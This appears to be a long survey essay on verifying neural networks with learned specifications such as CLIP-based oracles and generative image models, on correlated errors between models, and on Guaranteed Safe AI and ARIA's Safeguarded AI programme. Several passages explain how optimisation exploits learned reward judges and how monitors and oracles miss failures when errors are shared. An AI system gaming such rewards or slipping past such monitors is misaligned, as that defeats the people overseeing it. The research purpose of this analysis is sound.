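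Fine-tuning makes attacks harder but does not prevent them all. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still treats robustness and ordinary accuracy as a trade-off, and *FPT-Noise* (2025) describes existing defences as weak or slow. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends the approach to CLIP's text encoder, but leaves open whether an attacker could succeed by changing image and text together. For a monitor with fixed captions, the image encoder is the main concern because the attacker cannot change the text.

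Protecting against accidental changes seems easier. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP so that JPEG compression changes its embeddings less, and accuracy stays almost the same. That study does not test deliberate attacks.

Randomized smoothing can give a certificate, as in Nirala and colleagues' work on CLIP. If the most common answer under random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ has probability at least $p$, where $p > 0.5$, no change shorter than

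$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. Take $\sigma = 0.25$, with black at 0 and white at 1. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, $p$ is only known to be at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, so $R$ is 0.80. CLIP commonly takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours. Changing every value by one step out of 255 gives a total length of

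$$\frac{\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3}}{255} \approx 1.52.$$

Even this best case does not cover a one-step change to the whole image. More noise increases the possible radius but makes the photograph harder to recognise.

### Which remedies stop which search?

A proof that the oracle is robust rules out attacks that stay within the certified distance. Ordinary verifiers can attempt such a proof for small detectors like those of Xie and colleagues, but CLIP is too large for them, which leaves randomized smoothing. The proof does little to prevent the verifier's spurious counterexamples, because the oracle can still give nearby images the same wrong answer, and a smeared image from the generator may be far from any photograph.

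Kim and Sim apply a related idea to training. They replace the judge's reward $r(x)$ with the lowest reward near the image,

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho} r(x+\epsilon),$$

which removes the benefit of a narrow spike in the score. They estimate this minimum with a single step instead of proving a bound, and make a similar adjustment for small changes to the generator's weights. During one training run, the sharpness of the reward had correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 with the scores of two other judges. That is weak evidence of a cause, since all these quantities may simply change as training continues. The intervention is more convincing, because it raised both other judges' scores for all four training methods tested on one image generator.

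Several oracles help against all three searches if the oracles make different mistakes (the next section examines shared errors). An attacker has to fool them all with the same change. In training, Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with an object detector only partly solved the problem, since the generator still produced distorted objects. They then built a judge for such defects from about 200 images. Adding it to HPS raised realism on the separate benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* similarly finds that a preference judge restores some of the richness that a generator loses when it trains only to show the right objects.

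For a verifier, the effect depends on how the specification combines the oracles. If the classifier must answer "stop" only when both detectors report a sign, the verifier finds fewer spurious counterexamples, but the proof no longer covers signs that either detector misses. If one detector's report is enough, the proof covers more signs, but the verifier finds more spurious counterexamples.

An oracle held out of training can reveal exploitation by training but cannot prevent it. It can also sort the verifier's counterexamples before a person looks at them. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a generator on whether software can read the text in its images, and evaluates it with other judges. These judges need to be separate from the training reward. HPS and PickScore, for instance, are not fully separate from each other, because both are fine-tuned versions of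 CLIP. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) counts a result as neither a win nor a loss if the evaluator shares an encoder with the training reward or uses a closely related one. It also excludes judges that score one image at a time, because they cannot detect a generator that produces nearly the same picture every time. A held-out oracle can gradually lose its independence if developers use it to choose between versions or decide when to stop training, because it then becomes part of the search.

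Human review is best at catching what any viewer would notice. *GDRO* (2026) shows images that all receive full marks for readable text, although in some the text dominates the picture and most of the detail is gone. Such checks range from about ten thousand votes in Ye and colleagues' study to 30 prompts judged by one author in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. People can review the verifier's image counterexamples and samples from a trained generator, but not Conspec's lists of 512 numbers. They can stop an attack only if they compare the monitor's report with the image in time, and monitors are usually used because nobody can watch every image.

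## Is the method circular, and what guarantee survives?

A learned specification checks one unverified network against another, which looks circular. Written out, the objection has three steps:

1. The network under test needs a proof because it learned its behaviour from data, and nobody knows what it does on new inputs.
2. The specification oracle learned its behaviour in the same way.
3. A proof that relies on one untrusted network cannot make another more trustworthy.

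*Position* (2026), a paper on neural networks that solve logic problems, raises a similar objection to language models that check their own answers. It calls this circular because the model uses the same learned heuristics to check an answer as to produce it. It proposes a separate program that tests each answer against explicit rules, which takes less than a microsecond for a Sudoku grid. No such rules exist for snow, so anyone who fully accepts the objection has to give up on proofs about snowy signs.

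Two networks aren't equally doubtful just because both learned from data. A detector that only has to detect whether a photograph contains a stop sign may have learned from different photographs than the network being verified, and may have passed many more tests. The weakest part of the circularity objection is the claim that a proof relative to an untrusted network adds nothing.

### What a proof against an oracle adds

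Suppose a verifier proves, for every possible image $x$, that

$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{stop}.$$

If the classifier $f$ misses a stop sign, the detector $g$ must have missed it too, because otherwise $f$ would have answered "stop". On any collection of photographs, therefore,

$$\text{miss rate of } f \;\le\; \text{miss rate of } g.$$

This holds under any change of conditions, such as fog or a different country, because the proof covers every image. The argument is not circular, because it never assumes that $f$ is right. It replaces a question about $f$ with a question about $g$, which somebody still has to answer. It becomes circular only when $g$ gets its evidence from $f$, as when Conspec reads concepts from the classifier's own encoder, or when developers train a surrogate camera on the controller under test.

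The exchange is worthwhile only if people know more about $g$ than about $f$. If the only evidence about $g$ is a test on 5,000 labelled photographs, the developers could run $f$ on the same photographs and measure its miss rate without proving anything. The exchange is easier to justify if many users share one detector as $g$. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could publish specification networks as references. A detector that had passed tests on millions of photographs could support proofs about every manufacturer's network, including each retrained version.

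### Which of the oracle's errors matter

An oracle can miss a concept that is present or report one that is absent. Which error is dangerous depends on whether the oracle's answer appears in the property's premise or conclusion.

| Property | Oracle misses the concept | Oracle reports it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Concept in the premise: "if there is a stop sign, decelerate" | The image drops out of the proof, which can hide a fault | Possible spurious counterexample |
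| Concept in the conclusion: "if the output is 'truck', there are wheels" | Possible spurious counterexample | A violation stays hidden |

The word "not" reverses which error is dangerous. The earlier property "if the car accelerates, there is no pedestrian ahead" is logically equivalent to "if there is a pedestrian ahead, the car does not accelerate", so the dangerous error is missing a pedestrian.

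A single accuracy figure for the oracle is therefore not enough, because it combines harmful errors with inconvenient ones. A user who knows both error rates can choose a threshold that suits the property. Suppose a detector misses 2% of stop signs and reports a stop sign in 1% of images without one, and lowering the threshold changes these rates to 0.5% and 5%. The lower threshold is better in a premise, because the proof then leaves out fewer signs, while a higher threshold is better in a conclusion. If the same concept appears in both, the user can apply a different threshold in each.

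A more cautious threshold produces more spurious counterexamples, and one of these is enough to prevent a proof. A very cautious threshold may leave the user with many images to inspect and no proof.

The proof assumes that the generator correctly defines which images the network must handle. It does not cover images the generator cannot produce, and any nonsense images the generator does produce lead to spurious counterexamples.

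### From generated images to real ones

Let $y(x)$ be the correct label of an image $x$, and let $R$ be the set of real images that the network will face. With a generator $G$, the verifier proves the first of these statements, but the user wants the second:

$$\forall z \in Z:\; f(G(z)) = y(G(z)) \qquad\qquad \forall x \in R:\; f(x) = y(x).$$

Two further conditions are enough to get from one to the other:

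- **Coverage:** for every real image $x$ in $R$ there is a code $z$ in $Z$ such that $G(z)$ lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and shows the same class.
- **Robustness:** for every $z$ in $Z$, the classifier gives the same answer on all images within $\varepsilon$ of $G(z)$.

For any real image $x$, coverage supplies a suitable $z$, and then

$$f(x) = f(G(z)) = y(G(z)) = y(x).$$

The first equality follows from robustness, the second from the original proof and the third from coverage.

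A verifier can in principle prove robustness by treating the small change to each pixel as an additional input. It cannot prove coverage because nobody has a mathematical description of $R$, so coverage can only be checked on samples. The recall metric of Katz and colleagues measures the distances involved, but only for the images used to train their generator.

The two conditions also conflict, because coverage is easier to achieve with a large $\varepsilon$ and robustness with a small one. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter's generator matched real corrupted photographs with a mean squared error of about 0.005, which is a typical difference of $\sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.07$ per pixel value, or 18 steps out of 255. The largest difference in an image must be at least that large. Yet classifiers trained for provable robustness reach only about 35% certified accuracy when every pixel may change by up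 to 8 steps. For photographs like these, no $\varepsilon$ currently satisfies both conditions for most images. The method may work better on simpler images, such as handwritten digits.

### What 3,000 photographs can show

Suppose the robustness proof succeeds for some $\varepsilon$, and someone collects 3,000 fresh photographs, meaning ones that played no part in training the generator or choosing $Z$ and $\varepsilon$. For each photograph, a search finds a generated image within $\varepsilon$, and a person confirms that both show the same class. If a share $p$ of all such photographs were uncovered, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. It falls below 5% once

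$$p > 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

So one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of photographs from this source are uncovered.

This does not apply to photographs from a different source. Suppose the generator cannot produce half-buried signs, which appear in 0.05% of photographs from the town where the team collected its sample. The sample then has a 22% chance of containing none, so the test may well succeed. In a mountain village where snow half-buries one sign in five, the generator cannot produce at least 20% of the photographs.

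The team could instead run $f$ on the 3,000 photographs. If $f$ labels them all correctly, the same calculation bounds its error rate at 0.1%, with no generator or verifier. For a single network facing the same kind of photographs, this is simpler and just as strong. The coverage test has an advantage when the network changes. Its result does not depend on $f$, so after retraining, the developers only have to repeat the proofs. A direct test would need new photographs if the old results had influenced the retraining. The proof also holds equally for rare and common images, so it still applies if moderately heavy snow that the generator can draw becomes ten times as frequent.

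Neither test can show that failures are extremely rare. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion photographs without a failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Their conclusion was about ordinary programs, but a proof that depends on sampled coverage has the same limit.

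### Measuring perception errors instead of modelling images

For a controller, one can avoid the generator and collect statistics on the perception network's errors instead. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) treat the perception network's output as the true state plus an unknown error. They bound the error from recorded runs, then run a reachability analysis that allows for errors of that size.

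The bounds come from conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a limit on the next one. Take the largest error in each of $N$ recorded runs and sort these values as $e_{(1)} \le \dots \le e_{(N)}$. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ possible ranks. Therefore

$$\Pr\big[e_{\text{new}} \le e_{(k)}\big] \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil .$$

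With 1,500 runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 1,426, so the limit is the 75th-largest error. The formula requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or how the network works.

Perception errors often depend on the state. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the states into $M$ regions and calculate a separate limit for each, using $\alpha/M$ in place of $\alpha$. The chance that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is $\alpha$. They prove that the reachable states computed from these limits contain the system's true state throughout a run with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

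In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version on two simulated systems. One is the underpowered car that has to climb a hill, with a network that estimates its position from images. The other is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to get around a corner. For each system, they used 2,000 runs to set the limits and another 2,000 to check them.

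| | Car on a hill | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Intended share of runs within the limits | 95% | 95% |
| Measured share, across settings | 94.7 to 96.1% | 96.6 to 97.7% |
| Best result of the analysis | Reachable sets 21% smaller than with limits that depend on time | At least 21 cm from the walls |

The small shortfalls from 95% are within the range expected by chance for 2,000 runs. The analysis is slow, though. The best result for the hill took 256 hours, compared with 48 hours for the best version with time-dependent limits.

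These guarantees apply to the actual source of the images, not a surrogate camera. For a controller, that seems more useful than a proof that holds with certainty but only for generated images of unknown quality, especially since both papers question whether generative models are valid substitutes for a real environment. But under the guarantee, up to one run in 20 may still leave the predicted states. With seven regions, raising the confidence to 99.9% would take at least 6,999 recorded runs, and the limit in each region would then be the largest error recorded there.

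The method also assumes that new runs come from the same source as the recorded ones, with the same controller and the same mix of starting states. Li and colleagues give the absence of distribution shift as an example of a condition that must hold before such a proof applies to the real system. Geng and colleagues describe their hill experiment as a test under distribution shift because they blurred the images after training the perception network, but they also blurred the images in the runs used to set the limits. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle conditions absent from the perception network's training data, but it does not test conditions absent from the recorded runs.

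Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such bounds into a contract between the perception network and the rest of the system, along with the conditions under which they should hold. If the conditions fail, the component should report "unknown" instead of passing on an estimate. The contract makes the assumption visible, but somebody still has to detect that the conditions have changed. Checking a model against new data, as Peper and colleagues do, helps when the data are available before deployment.

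### What if both networks make the same mistakes?

Suppose a classifier misses 3% of stop signs and a detector misses 2%. Of 10,000 signs, the classifier misses 300. The verifier can expose one of these misses only if the detector reports the sign, because otherwise the property holds whatever the classifier outputs.

If the errors are independent, the detector misses 2% of those 300 signs, or 6. The other 294 violate the property, so the proof cannot succeed until the developers fix them all. But if all 200 signs that the detector misses are among the 300 that the classifier misses, only 100 violate the property. The developers could fix those 100, obtain a proof, and still have a classifier that misses 2% of signs.

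Software engineers have long known that independent work does not guarantee independent errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

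About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180°. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes on the same parts.

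*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Combining programs still helped, since a single program failed on 387 tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. Shared errors reduce the benefit of a second opinion but need not eliminate it.

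Image classifiers share errors too. Researchers measure this with error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. It is 0 for independent errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that convolutional networks are more consistent with each other than people are, even when their architectures differ. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) gives an average of 0.32 between people. It also reports that networks trained without labels make errors on the same images as networks trained with them.

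*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 vision-language models that answer questions about images. Their scores on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters.

The next table applies these values to the stop-sign example. It is only an illustration, because the studies used different tasks and models with much higher error rates.

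| Overlap between the two networks' errors | Signs both miss, out of 10,000 | Classifier's misses that violate the property |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 6 | 294 |
| Same consistency as two people | 84 | 216 |
| Same correlation as two families of models | 133 | 167 |
| Same correlation as models in one family | 166 | 134 |
| As large as possible | 200 | 100 |

Even the overlap in errors found between people makes joint misses 14 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. The true overlap may be somewhat smaller than such studies suggest, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer, and good models will all be marked wrong on those.

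Better models do not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. A better oracle still makes fewer errors, but a good network under test may share a larger proportion of them.

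Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others, which is close to the role of a specification oracle. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the grading model had got wrong. In a specification oracle, the first kind of error would hide a fault in the network, and the second would produce a spurious counterexample.

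Adding more oracles is of limited help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows examples in which three separately trained vision-language models give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

### Choosing an oracle that errs differently

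Xie and colleagues advise using different training data and, preferably, a different architecture. The evidence is stronger for changing the data. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that training the same architecture on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the style of paintings reduced the overlap in errors more than changing the architecture and keeping the data. The data probably have to differ this much in kind, because a second collection of photographs from the same streets may have the same gaps as the first.

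Image generators used as classifiers could also help check a small detector before it goes into a specification. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested generators such as Imagen in this role and found that their errors resemble people's more than those of ordinary classifiers do. The generators themselves are far too large for a verifier to handle.

Before using one model to check another, users should also find out whether the two share a component. *African or European Swallow?* (2024) reports that CLIP's classification errors carry over to larger vision-language models built on its image encoder, so such a model would be a poor independent check on CLIP.

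The overlap is easy to measure when it is large. On 10,000 labelled photographs of stop signs, 6 joint misses are easy to distinguish from 133. But Butler and Finelli argue that at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require, no experiment can justify assuming independence, and informal arguments for it are too weak.

### How far do the best defences go?

Wu and colleagues propose inspecting the counterexamples, which is a strong defence because the conclusion does not depend on the oracle. If the image clearly shows a stop sign and the classifier labels it "speed limit", the classifier has a fault, however the generator produced the image. The fault may not matter much if no camera would ever record anything similar.

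A proof has no such safeguard, because it covers infinitely many images and its value depends on the oracle being adequate for all of them, including those nobody has looked at. Inspecting counterexamples therefore justifies using learned specifications to search for faults, but does little to support a successful proof. Wu and colleagues say that after a successful proof, the generator represents a large class of inputs on which the classifier is known to be robust. This is true of generated images, but extends to real photographs only to the extent that coverage and pixel robustness hold.

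Another defence is that the oracle may have an easier task. Xie and colleagues' detectors only had to recognise one type of sign, while the networks under test had to tell 43 apart. An oracle also doesn't have to react within milliseconds or fit into a car's computer. But it has to be small enough for a verifier to handle, which is often a stricter limit. Xie and colleagues' detectors had 15 hidden neurons, fewer than the 36 in the classifiers under test. Some cases also remain hard despite the easier task. A sign half-buried in snow is difficult for both a detector and a classifier, just as several of Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes on the same geometry.

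Checking a network against an imperfect oracle can still expose inconsistencies. If the two disagree about whether an image shows a stop sign, at least one is wrong, and a verifier can find such disagreements among images that no test set contains. The oracle is useful here if it errs on different images from the network under test, even if it is no more accurate overall. If the verifier proves that the two never disagree, both may still be wrong on the same images, and the proof doesn't measure how often. Estimating that requires comparing the oracle with labelled photographs from the place where the system will operate.

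## What do learned specifications mean for guaranteed safe AI?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that David Dalrymple and others proposed in 2024. They want powerful AI systems to meet safety standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, through proofs as well as tests. As *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarises the design, the AI's outputs reach the world only after passing through three components:

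- A **world model** describes mathematically what would happen as a result of each output.
- A **safety specification** defines which of these effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the output meets the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

The guarantee is usually a bound, such as "in this model, the probability of harm is at most $\beta$". Katz and colleagues' taxiing proof has the same structure on a small scale. The surrogate camera and the equations of motion form the world model, and "the aircraft stays on the runway" is the specification.

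### Which parts can safely be learned?

An untrusted network can safely supply the proof. Suppose the world model is $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$, and the claim is that $x$ never leaves the range from −1 to 1 if it starts there. One way to prove this is with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never grows as the system runs. If a network proposes $V(x) = x^2$, a short calculation confirms it:

$$V(0.5\,x) = 0.25\,x^2 \le V(x).$$

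If the network produces a function that doesn't work, the same calculation rejects it. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, calls such learned functions neural certificates. A network does the difficult search, and a small trusted program checks the result.

A learned world model has no such safeguard. If a network learned the rule $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$ from poor data but the real system follows $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t$, the certificate still passes the check even though the real system soon leaves the range.

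Dalrymple and others therefore grade world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| World model, from weakest to strongest | Role of learning |
|---|---|
| No explicit model | None in the model, since there isn't one |
| Trained simulator that nobody can read | Supplies the whole model |
| Trained network that writes causal models | Supplies the models, but people can compare them with scientific ones |
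| Causal models that experts have fully audited | May help with the writing |
| Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical law | May help with the writing and the proof |
| No model, because the guarantee covers every possible world | None |

The scale for specifications is similar. Black boxes, such as a network trained on human judgements of good and bad behaviour, rank near the bottom. Specifications made of parts that people can read and check rank higher. The top is a complete formal account of everything people might want in any situation, which is far out of reach.

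A GAN used in place of a camera ranks near the bottom of the first scale, and CLIP used to detect concepts ranks near the bottom of the second. A property can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, Xie and colleagues' stop-sign proof covers every possible image, so it needs no model of which images occur, but it relies on a learned detector to define a stop sign.

### Where does the checking stop?

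A proof in a learned world model is useful only if the model is accurate, so somebody has to specify what "accurate" means. The specification could require that the outcomes the model allows always include what really happens, but this requirement refers to every real situation, and nobody has a formula for those. A second network could check whether the model's predictions are realistic, but it would need a standard too, and so would any network used to check it. Adding another network may not help anyway, because it can share the first one's blind spots, as the filters in Riccio and Tonella's study probably did.

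Researchers have proposed several places to stop.

| Stopping point | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Human-readable model | Readers can notice what is missing | Simplification: Yang and Rinard's road has eleven parameters and no shadows |
| Physical law | Well-tested rules for motion, heat and light | Enormous computation, and no definition of "stop sign" or "harm" |
| Probabilistic program (code with random choices) | A readable account of what can happen and how often | The probabilities still come from data or judgement |
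| Human review | A check against what people meant | Time, and reviewers who miss things |
| Bound on the remaining uncertainty | A limit on how much an error in the model matters | Evidence for the bound, which may be hard to collect |

Physical law seems the firmest of these, but people disagree about how far it applies. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who helped develop the idea of provably safe AI, argues that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter replies that engineers rarely derive their models from that theory, and instead use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, many of them fitted to measurements. On this view, someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure. Both can be right, since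 a complete theory may still be useless for calculating how a large system behaves.

Human review works best when people judge examples instead of formulas. Mavridou and colleagues propose REACT, a tool in which a language model lists several possible meanings of an English requirement. The tool then shows the user scenarios in which these meanings differ, and the user accepts or rejects each scenario. For the rover that must follow a path to a traffic cone, a scenario might show it leaving the path and returning before it reaches the cone. An engineer can decide, without reading a formula, whether that should count as success. But this review would not test the separate assumption that CLIP recognises the cone.

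A bound on the remaining uncertainty is useful because it doesn't require a perfect model. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters. If the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most $\beta$ whenever the model is right, then

$$\Pr[\text{harm}] \le \beta + \gamma.$$

If $\beta$ is one in a million and $\gamma$ is 1%, the total is about 1%, and a stronger proof that made $\beta$ a thousand times smaller would hardly change it. When part of the model is learned, $\gamma$ is likely to be the larger term, and more verification does not reduce it.

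### The critics' case

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof ruled out certain bugs, but it did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

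Dickson doubts that anyone can build the world model for the most serious threats. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its starting state, and mapping a millionth of a brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes. Even with a valid proof about a machine, a user would still have to establish that their own machine matches the one in the proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also considers the biological proposals far beyond current science. Hatfield-Dodds supports formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

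One commenter on Dickson's post objects that the actual proposals are narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That specification is much easier to write because it can start from a list of known sequences, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

Software has the same problem. Another commenter accepts that a program could carry a proof of its own behaviour, but asks how anyone would prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The proof would need a description of everything the program could harm. Omohundro proposes protecting the server instead, by designing software, cryptography and hardware that a defined class of attackers provably cannot break. This replaces "the AI does no harm" with properties that engineers can write down, though it leaves out harm that doesn't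 involve the protected systems.

### Can a model be rough and still sound?

The main reply to Dickson is that a world model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That prediction can be true without being precise, and it may be all a safety proof needs. Such a model is an over-approximation of the world, like the ranges a verifier uses for neurons.

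A good answer to the objection about starting data is that a proof can begin from a range of states, as the taxiing proof does, so nobody has to measure one state perfectly. Li and colleagues found that the safety guarantees they surveyed often depend on such conditions, and they ask researchers to state them explicitly.

The reply works less well for the model as a whole, because an over-approximation has to be tight as well as sound. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but no action can be proved safe in it. A commenter on the reply asks how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and another calls it "risible" to claim that useful ones are feasible.

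Images are a small-scale example of this difficulty. The set of all possible images is sound but far too large. A generator can define a much tighter set, but that set may leave out some snowy signs. Learning is attractive where nobody knows how to write a set that is both tight and sound.

Dickson also says the advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme, answers that a specification may contain probabilities. The published reply distinguishes several kinds of proof. The verifier might prove that the probability of failure is at most 1%. A weaker proof shows only that a calculation would approach a correct bound if it ran long enough, so the estimate at any moment could still be too low. Either could be valuable, but both hold only relative to the world model.

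If the model may be wrong, a runtime monitor can compare its predictions with sensor readings and switch control to a simpler backup system when they differ. The reply mentions a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how large the error in this approximation can be, but a monitor could detect when real shots differ from what the approximation predicts.

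The commenter who used the word "risible" considers monitoring an excellent idea but asks why a guarantee would make it necessary. It is necessary because the guarantee holds only under a condition, which the monitor checks. The more serious problem is that the monitor may not check it reliably. Comparing a ball's measured path with a predicted one is easy, but a monitor for camera images often needs another trained network, which can miss problems, as Hu and colleagues' concept monitor did.

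The backup system also has to take over in time. A design called black-box simplex addresses this by proving, over a short horizon, that the backup can still bring the system to safety. This works even when the main controller is too complicated to verify, but it requires knowing the system's state and how it will change over the next few steps.

### A robot that learns what a spill looks like

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety system in which both the world model and the specification are learned. Their latent safety filter keeps a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag or knocking over cluttered objects. These failures are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define with equations.

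A world model turns camera images into a latent state $z$ and predicts the next state $F(z,a)$ after an action $a$. A classifier trained on labelled examples gives each state a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure. The filter then estimates the best margin that the robot can still maintain:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V\big(F(z,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Suppose a fast pull on the bag leads to a state with a margin of 0.3, after which a spill with a margin of −0.2 is unavoidable. A slow pull leads to a state where the robot can keep the margin at 0.4. The classifier accepts both states, but $V$ is −0.2 after the fast pull and 0.4 after the slow one, so the filter replaces the fast pull. The filter can replace actions chosen by a person steering the arm by remote control as well as those chosen by a learned controller.

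Calculating $V$ exactly is infeasible, so reinforcement learning approximates it, and there is no proof even relative to the learned world model. The evidence comes from simulations and experiments with a real robot arm.

The same group has since documented two kinds of failure. Junwon Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy point out that the world model can make overconfident predictions in situations unlike its training data, so the filter may treat a dangerous action as safe. Their revised filter estimates the model's uncertainty and avoids states where that uncertainty is too high. This helps only if the estimate rises when the predictions go wrong.

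The other failure comes from what the camera can't measure. Nakamura, Bajcsy and Matthew Kim studied overheating, using a pan of wax on a heater. An ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature, and filters trained only on its images could learn to avoid images that showed the failure instead of preventing it. Adding other sensor data during training improved the filter, even when the robot later had only the ordinary camera, but somebody first had to realise that temperature mattered.

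### The Safeguarded AI programme in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could control critical physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

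The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities a specialised machine-learning team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. Ammann, now the director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

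ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove properties of widely used software and hardware. A further call opened on 4 September 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, teams work in eight-week sprints, and a central partner attacks each verified system to test it. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

So far, ARIA describes more plans than finished tools, and the open-source toolkit is still under construction. The most concrete result on the programme's main page comes from a pharmaceutical supply chain team that interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall.

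The change of focus largely avoids the problem of learned specifications. A firewall's inputs are data packets with a defined format, so engineers can specify exactly which ones it must block. The programme's longer-term aims still include systems with neural controllers, robots and medical devices, for which exact specifications are harder to write. Ammann expects that, as proof search improves, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to write and audit specifications, with tools that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

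### Foundation models as assistants

Zheng and colleagues propose a way to use large pretrained models without assuming their outputs are true. Their Foundation Model Assurance Stack combines system design, testing and verification with a safety layer that works while the system runs.

A vision-language model can help turn a camera image into a symbolic world model, such as a list of objects with their positions and an estimate of how certain each is. Formal reasoning starts from this list, so a verifier could prove that a car brakes whenever the list contains a pedestrian within 20 metres, without analysing the vision model. At run time, a monitor switches to a verified backup controller if it detects a problem.

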